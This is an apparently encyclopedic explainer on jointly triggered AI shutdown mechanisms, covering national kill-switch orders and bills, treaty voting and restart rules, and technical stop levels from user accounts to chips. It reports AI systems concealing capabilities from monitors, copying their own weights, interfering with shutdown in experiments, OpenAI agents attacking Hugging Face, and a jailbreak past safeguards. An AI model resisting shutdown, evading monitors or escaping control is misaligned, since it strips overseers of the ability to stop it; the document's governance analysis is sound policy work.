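# Global AI shutdown mechanisms that need international agreement to trigger

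## What a jointly triggered shutdown is, and why national switches fall short

A joint shutdown mechanism would stop specified artificial intelligence (AI) activity across borders once a set number of states agreed to stop it. No such mechanism exists, but there are treaty drafts and chip designs for one, and some older treaties work in a similar way. Since the summer of 2026, there has also been a political argument about whether individual governments should have their own "kill switch". People who want a joint mechanism fear that a very capable AI system could do enormous damage or escape human control, and that no company or government acting alone could stop it everywhere.

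A complete design has to settle five things:

- What must stop: one misbehaving system, every copy of a model, or a whole class of activity, such as training above a certain size.
- The means of stopping: a legal order to a company, a cut in a data centre's power or network connection, or a control inside the chips themselves.
- The evidence: what the deciding states have to know, and from whom, before they may act.
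- The decision rule: whose approval counts, and how many approvals suffice.
- The restart rule: who must agree before the stopped activity may resume.

The trigger is the decision that starts the shutdown, together with the rule for making that decision. A key holder is a state or body whose approval counts toward the trigger. An emergency switch-off turns off one system and may be over in a day. A halt is a lasting stop to a class of AI activity, and because it could last for years, the rule for restarting matters about as much as the trigger.

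These details have mostly been missing from public debate. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, on what, or when.

### Compute, weights and votes

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the model, known as inference, means applying the finished weights to a request to produce an answer. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips that are mostly in data centres.

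Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but running a single copy takes far less computing power. The model's weights are stored in a file, and Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. A state can therefore stop a training run by closing the data centre where it is happening, but closing a data centre that runs a finished model stops only the copies in that building.

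A joint decision can require unanimity, consensus or a supermajority. Unanimity means that every key holder votes yes. Consensus, in diplomatic usage, requires only that nobody formally objects, so a state with doubts can let the decision pass by staying silent. A supermajority is a fixed share above half, such as two thirds. Rules that count votes can all be written as k-of-n, meaning that any k of the n key holders are enough to approve the decision, with unanimity written as n-of-n.

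A veto is a particular key holder's right to block a decision however the others vote. If decisions must be unanimous, every key holder has a veto. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it takes two key holders acting together to block a decision. The United Nations Security Council uses both a vote threshold and vetoes. A substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and a "no" from any of the five permanent members defeats it.

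### Arrangements that look similar

A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local shutdown is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. But the company decides alone, and Vermeer does not think its incentives favour shutting the model down. A shutdown disrupts the business and leaves competitors running.

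A national kill switch gives a government the legal power to decide on a shutdown and order the company to carry it out. Nearly every politician who used the phrase "kill switch" in 2026 meant this kind.

A standing ban has no trigger, because it is already in force and nobody has to weigh evidence and declare that the moment has come. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would forbid superintelligence and pause work on advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

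Voluntary pauses leave the evidence and the decision with the developer. The best-known promise of this kind is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from several countries accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies set their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Governments hosted the summit and welcomed the promises, but none gained the power to trigger a shutdown.

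### The June 2026 order

The nearest thing to an AI kill switch so far came from US export law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

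Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to require a single company to get a licence for a given kind of export, effective immediately and without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly, usually about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but that none had been this broad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil also counts as exporting it to that person's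 home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Commerce invoked a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also invoked a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

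Commerce would probably reply that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the same regulations weaken that argument, because they exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a patient engineer can work back from it to source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its authority was at least plausible on its face. He suggested that one could argue some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help to build cyber weapons. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech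 sued over the order on 23 June.

The facts were as unclear as the law, and no neutral party was responsible for deciding who was right. Rozenshtein reports that, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and repair the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The company argued that if regulators applied that standard to everybody, new releases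 would essentially stop across the industry.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users worldwide regained access to Fable on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

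Measured against the five parts, the June switch was strong on means and weak on nearly everything else. Its means, the threat of prosecution, worked within hours. The switch cut off public access to two models for far more people than the order named. The evidence stayed private. The decision rule and the restart rule were both the judgement of one cabinet secretary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

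Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would write such a power into law. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cites the attack earlier in July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

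The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, would give shutdown authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. In proportion to the incident, the order could require a company to stop running a model, cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify.

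The bill would cover an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices, and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would revise these definitions annually. The bill would not cover purely personal, academic or non-commercial operators.

The Secretary could act after any of four kinds of incident:

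- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

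Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

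The bill is a much better switch than the June letter, but it has gaps. None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover one of the two events its sponsors cite for it. The June case is also a doubtful fit, because the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred" and Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had led to any harm. The emergency power is aimed at systems in use, with no express power to stop a training run. Apart from the petition and the appeal, the bill also has no provision for ending an order and restarting a system.

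By 26 November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended at the turn of the year. Voters seem to support the idea. His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. President Trump is the larger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump will still be president.

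### California and the United Kingdom

California, home to most of the companies concerned, began its own inquiry on 18 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking state agencies and outside experts to report by 16 November on whether the state could require an AI kill switch (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Many headlines described the order itself as a kill switch, though it only requested advice. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down fully and promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

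The report came out on the day it was due and proposes a more careful design than the federal one. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a model to stop before it did any damage if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. The proposal has no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could not propose new bills before 7 December.

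The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in mid-September. The reason is in the title of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, a quotation that continues "created in the US". A British switch would stop systems in Britain, but the systems that worry people are mostly American. This objection to a purely British switch is hard to answer, though it is much weaker against a switch that Britain controlled jointly with the United States.

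### What one state's switch cannot do

The first weakness of national switches is their uneven reach. The June order took two models offline worldwide in one evening because Anthropic is an American company and the weights never left its servers. Had the weights been on a server in another country, under an operator with no business in the United States, the same order would have accomplished nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit. Its definitions do not mention nationality, but its fines and orders would work only where American courts have some hold over the company, and it allows investigations abroad only as far as applicable law permits. The bill also would not cover a person who downloads published weights and runs them privately, because that person would not meet its revenue test.

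Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is trivial but calls doing the same globally "an almost impossible thing to do". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), writing in Lawfare just after the June controls ended, argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

Governments are also less willing to stop their own developers while foreign ones carry on, because they would bear all the drawbacks of the stop but gain only part of the safety. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, judged that the June cut-off had caused confusion and hurt the people who defend computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. That cut-off affected only two models for eighteen days, and a halt of several years would give rivals much more time to advance. In September, Trump was already urging American companies to press on and stay ahead of China.

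The second weakness of a national switch is that it affects people who have no say in it. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them live under other governments, and the order was directed at foreigners in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the US government alone decided to withdraw the model and then to bring it back. Lutnick said the two weeks had been spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Several European politicians responded by calling for more sovereign AI in Europe, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

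When a state builds its own models to escape a foreign switch, it makes the problem of reach worse by adding another place the switch does not cover.

There is still a good case for keeping the power national, because one government can act faster and is easier to hold accountable. One official signed one letter and the models were gone the same night, whereas several states would first have to share their evidence, which may be secret, and persuade one another. The Lieu and Moran bill would require a named Secretary to report to Congress and defend the order in court, and even the June letter drew a lawsuit within eleven days. A committee of states would have no electorate that could remove it, and no court above it unless its founders created one.

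National control does not guarantee any of this. The June letter was confidential, and the public learned of it because Anthropic announced it. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government's block came without that protection.

Speed matters most when one identifiable system is misbehaving on servers that one government can reach, and Vermeer believes local interventions could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The case for joint control is strongest when a halt would fail unless it held in several countries at once. The participating states would still need national powers, because a vote among governments can take effect at a data centre only if some authority has the legal right to give its operator orders. As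 of early December 2026, the United States, where most of the leading developers are, had no statute written for that purpose.

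## The treaty and policy proposals, read for their triggers

Researchers and campaigners have written several proposals for stopping AI development across borders, some of them complete treaty texts with voting rules. The proposals differ most on when the stop should begin. Some would halt large training runs as soon as the treaty came into force, while others would let development continue and give governments a way to stop it later.

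### Building the switch before deciding to use it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has published a proposal of each kind. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if companies built it any time soon.

In May 2025, two of those researchers proposed an "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. Governments would build it in advance and decide later whether to use it. Barnett and Scher want a halt, but they know that most people do not yet agree. They think it should be much less controversial that humanity needs the ability to halt. Someone who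 doubts that AI could escape human control might still want the switch in case terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. The switch would therefore have several levels, which could differ in how long the halt lasted and which activities it covered.

A halt could have three stages. The first responds to an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. The second is a pause of months to years, during which governments work out something more durable. The third is a moratorium of years or longer. Governments could also skip the first stage by halting before anything goes wrong.

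The trigger is the least finished part of Barnett and Scher's proposal. They mention the US government, the United Nations Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders of the switch. The US government could act alone, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members could block a decision there. The paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, including who should hold the switch, which dangers call for which level, and how many false alarms the world should accept to avoid missing a real one. The halt would end once the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, but Barnett and Scher do not say who would judge that.

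They asked whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do it, and how he could influence development abroad. The June 2026 order partly answered this by showing that an administration could get two models taken offline within hours. It did not test whether an administration could stop a training run, or a developer in another country.

Barnett and Scher also describe a way of stopping AI that involves no vote. The United States and China could each threaten to sabotage any project of the other's that looked dangerous, so either could force a stop alone. This works only if each country can see what the other is building and can disrupt it before it gives the other a decisive advantage. They call relying on this reckless. One of their main concerns is that it is hard to predict whether those two conditions will hold, and they also rate the risk of war as high. They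 add that keeping the arrangement stable might take so much coordination that the two countries would end up with something close to an Off Switch anyway.

### A halt that begins with the treaty

MIRI published its full treaty text in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, no longer leave the halt for later. Their agreement would ban large training runs from the start. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a chip performs, and sets these limits:

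- Above 10^24 FLOP, new training runs are banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs approval and inspectors may monitor it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Further training of models that already exist is banned above 10^23 FLOP.

Hobbyists would rarely come near the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, because reaching it would take around a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The upper limit is deliberately tight. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that limit to train its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. By then, 50 to 100 models were already over the limit. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much.

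A fixed limit also becomes looser over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held since mid-2025, a model trained just under the limit in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with four or five times as many operations in mid-2025. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

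The coalition would try to include every country, since a halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up. But those two countries would run it as the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others later. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The Council would decide by consensus, and any of its members could veto the technical body's decisions.

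For training runs between the two limits, inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. In k-of-n terms, permission is 2-of-2, so either country can prevent a run by refusing. A hesitant country therefore stops the training, whereas a veto usually lets such a country block action against a danger.

Once training has begun, however, the technical body can order a pause of one run or a whole class of runs if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers the runs safe to continue. This is the part of the agreement most like an emergency trigger. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could apparently each overrule a pause on a domestic run. The article on training does not expressly allow inspectors to withdraw an approval partway through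 a run.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can also act alone to immediately change the FLOP limits, the boundaries of banned research, or the amount of computing power people may own without monitoring. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and either country can block that approval.

An inspection of a suspected secret site also needs consensus. This seems to me the weakest of the voting rules, because it lets the United States and China, the two countries best placed to cheat, each block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both to keep watching each other through their own intelligence services. The most drastic measure in the agreement needs no prior vote. Any member could act alone against a project if it had credible evidence that the project was heading for superintelligence, using force as a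 last resort, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, though they say the details are open to debate:

- a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, meaning the problems of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- broad agreement on which alignment methods would work for superintelligence;
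- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- an internationally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The conditions appear in the explanation of the treaty, but the articles on amendment and duration do not require anyone to lift the halt once the world has met them. An amendment needs the consensus of the Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt going indefinitely, and the two together could end it over the objections of every other member. Other members can suggest amendments but cannot vote on them. A country can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

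A closely related draft spreads the votes much more widely, across a council of fifteen. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same FLOP limits. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and a conference of all the treaty's member states elects the other ten members. Most decisions need a simple majority. To change the limits, the council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could tighten the halt even if the United States and China both objected.

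The council could also loosen the treaty with six votes, because the FLOP limits are technical details that it can raise by majority. Amending the treaty itself takes the agreement of every member state. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft is also less strict about medium-sized runs. The developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within thirty days and has not asked for more time.

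### Stops that follow from a measurement

In 2023, before either draft was written, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which, like the MIRI agreement, sets a standing ceiling on training. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the ceiling was 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times lower than MIRI's, and member states were to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling.

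A yearly review is slow for this field. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, the same ceiling allows considerably more capable models by the next meeting. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who suggest revising such limits as often as every couple of months.

Nobody knows where to set the limit on training compute. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for international rules ranges from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals set several thresholds. For example, Tolga Bilge's treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

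*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Despite the name, it is mostly another ceiling: a training run that would exceed a fixed amount of compute triggers the stop. The paper rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because a test can only find a danger that somebody has thought of. Compute is easier to measure, and a limit on it applies before the model exists.

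Capability tests would still help set the ceiling. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, a panel of experts would know to lower the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to make such changes quickly, and they point to the European Commission, which can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

One part of the design does allow a deliberate shutdown. Chips would need a new operating licence each time they used up a set amount of computing, and whoever issued the licences could refuse to renew them. Al Ramiah and colleagues say this could be a national regulator or a treaty body. Several states might control renewals jointly through a treaty body, but if national regulators issued the licences, each government could refuse renewal on its own, without an international vote.

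Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty of their own, the conditional AI safety treaty of March 2025. It relies on the tests that the pause-button paper rejects as a trigger. A compute threshold determines only which models get close scrutiny. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, then examine those models periodically during training. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must make sure its development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

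This proposal has no international vote. The institutes judge the risk and each government carries out the pause. The recommendations include no rule for restarting and do not specify how many institutes must agree to a pause. If the British institute found a model too dangerous and the American one did not, the proposal would provide no way to resolve the disagreement.

The proposal is also unclear about the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause follows only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. For many real models, an institute would probably be unable to establish either. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that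 a model may do well on biology questions yet be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. He recommends tests that would settle the question for policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts.

### Halt now, or keep a switch in reserve

A standing halt and a reserve switch differ most when governments cannot agree. The ban then stays in place under a standing halt, while development continues under a reserve switch that needs unanimity. A government that distrusts its rivals or is undecided therefore helps prolong the ban under the first design and development under the second.

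Barnett and Scher's main argument for the reserve switch is that governments that would refuse to give up AI's benefits today might agree to build the means of stopping it later. Meanwhile, hospitals and businesses would keep getting better AI, and governments could see how the dangers developed before deciding how much to stop.

Scher and colleagues think waiting could make the switch useless, for several reasons. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous capability, so governments might not know they had reached the limit until they were past it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as stop further training, and that requires much more intrusive monitoring. While governments waited, chips would spread to more places, and some governments might build secret data centres.

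Improvements in training methods make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the MIRI agreement requires no permission below that level. Sudden breakthroughs could shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

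A reserve switch also depends on governments recognising when to use it. Barnett and Scher hope that a small disaster or a failed escape attempt by an AI system might warn them, but they admit that people disagree about what evidence is convincing. A vote would probably expose those disagreements just when governments needed to act.

The case against halting now is that the losses are certain and the danger is disputed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone could reasonably refuse if they put the chance at one in a million, or prefer the reserve switch if they think 10% is about right but expect clear warning signs in time.

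I find the engineering argument against waiting strong, because an unused switch covers less each year, but that argument does not make a halt any easier to negotiate. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they proposed a gradual route, beginning with joint declarations, hotlines and notice of large training runs. The early stages of that route would build much of what a reserve switch needs. By contrast, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft advises governments against merely keeping the option open, on the grounds that the situation probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

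People also disagree about what should happen after the stop. A "controlled takeoff" would let developers continue towards more powerful AI, but slowly and under supervision, with short pauses when something looked wrong. A "global shutdown" would stop that progress, possibly for decades.

The case for a controlled takeoff rests largely on the hope that AI systems can do the alignment research. If they can, a short pause might be enough, and a halt of decades would delay the tools that could solve the problem. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But they doubt that early systems would be capable enough, and more capable ones would be riskier. The systems would also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable, before anyone could rely on their research.

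The trigger depends on different judgements in the two approaches. In a controlled takeoff, officials would have to judge repeatedly whether the latest model was safe enough for the next step, and a single wrong judgement could be disastrous. A shutdown needs fewer such judgements, since inspectors mostly check whether a training run is over the limit. The hard judgement comes at the end, when somebody has to decide that it is safe to resume. The MIRI agreement would also end with something like a controlled takeoff, because one of its suggested conditions for lifting the halt is a monitored international project to build advanced AI carefully.

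### The proposals side by side

Only the MIRI agreement and the book website's draft give a council of states a defined vote on the halt. The conditional treaty has no international vote, and the pause button could operate without one.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | Voting rule | Scope | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch (Barnett and Scher) | Undecided; could be an emergency or a decision to halt before one | Undecided; US government, Security Council or a coalition | None chosen | Dangerous development and deployment, at several levels | "Justified confidence" in safety; no named judge |
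| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Entry into force; technical body can also pause permitted runs | United States and China, with a technical body | Consensus; either country can veto | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research; existing models stay in use | Consensus of both countries; conditions only suggested |
| Book website's draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Entry into force; agency can also pause permitted runs | Fifteen-member council, with an agency | Mostly simple majority | Same FLOP limits | Majority to raise the limits; every member state to amend the treaty |
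| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes; governments carry out the pause | No international vote | Development of the model in question | None |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training run over the compute ceiling, or refusal of a chip licence | National regulator or treaty body | No international vote needed if regulators are national | Training above the ceiling | Renewal of the licence |
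| 2023 compute cap (Miotti and Wasil) | Entry into force | Member states | Scholefield and colleagues report none | Training above 10^21 FLOP | Ceiling reviewed at least yearly |

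## What would be stopped, and by what means

An order to stop an AI system has to direct someone to take a specific action, such as closing an account, pulling a cable or disconnecting a chip. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts these actions into levels. Each level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has technical control there, which may not be the company that built the AI. Actions at the same level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

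The table applies the idea to six levels, from the user's account down to the chip. The speeds are rough judgements that assume the owner cooperates.

| Level | Who controls it | Likely speed | What else stops | Whom a joint order must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Company offering the model | Minutes to hours | Legitimate users' work, if the cut-off is broad | That company, through its home government |
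| Running model | Whoever operates the servers | Minutes to hours | Every product that uses the model | Every operator with a copy |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The customer's other work in that account | Each provider, perhaps in several countries |
| Network links | Data-centre operator or internet provider | Minutes for one site | Other services on the same links | Every provider that connects the site |
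| Power | Data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Seconds, or longer for an orderly shutdown | Every customer in the building | Government of the host country |
| Chip | Data-centre operator; a licence issuer in some proposals | Seconds, or until a licence runs out | Only the work on those chips | The operator or the licence issuer |

Cutting off users is the mildest option, but it does not restrict how a company uses the model internally. A ban on public access would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved.

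Officials can often stop a running AI agent without dealing with the model itself. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces output. If that output is a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to an email account must carry it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. Some AI systems have interfered with a shutdown in laboratory experiments, but Financial Express notes that the results of one recent study do not show that AI systems would resist a shutdown in real use. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get around.

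Suspending the developer's cloud account is most useful when the developer refuses to cooperate or cannot be found, because the cloud provider can do it without the developer's help. Cutting network links isolates a data centre, but models inside it can keep running and training can continue. Cutting the power stops both, but data centres usually have backup generators, so an order to the electricity company alone would not be enough.

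Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop operating if none arrived. Officials would shut the chips down by withholding the message. Dividing control of that message among several states is a separate engineering problem.

Before choosing a level, officials need to know where the incident is coming from. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that they then find the least disruptive action that would end it, identify and contact the owner, and decide how to check that the action worked. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, a government trying to shut the agents down would not have known which company to contact.

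### A training run in one known data centre

This is the easiest case. The host government can order the operator to end the run and, if the operator refuses, have the power cut. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI, 2025) describes shutting down AI systems in data centres as relatively straightforward technically and rates data-centre controls as ready to use. Only one government has to carry out the joint order, but if it will not act, the other states have no easy way to stop the run themselves.

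Developers save the weights at intervals during training, so after a run is stopped they can resume it from the last saved copy in another data centre. A useful order would therefore have to cover the stored files and the developer's other chips as well as the run itself.

Ordering the developer to delete the files would not be enough, because an outsider cannot easily confirm a deletion. Copying weights is quick, and a model that has had further training may be hard to recognise. Perez describes how the US Federal Trade Commission made a photo company, Everalbum, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead make companies preserve the weights, which would help investigators but mean that someone has to guard them.

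### A commercial model served from many countries

A popular model may run in dozens of data centres, but a developer that controls all of them can withdraw the model everywhere from one office, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

Perez compares this kind of control to that of a search engine. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Google could be required to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name. One order to Google limited access to material on many websites, so the person did not have to pursue each publisher.

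Courts have disagreed about how far such orders may reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove results worldwide, but the Court of Justice declined to require this in a later case. States in a joint mechanism could avoid part of this dispute if each issued the same order under its own law.

If the developer refuses, the states have to turn to the cloud providers and data centres. They would need cooperation in every country that hosts a copy of the AI system, because users cut off from one copy might connect to another. This is a much larger job than stopping the system through the developer, with more companies to contact and more unrelated services at risk.

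### Weights on unknown machines

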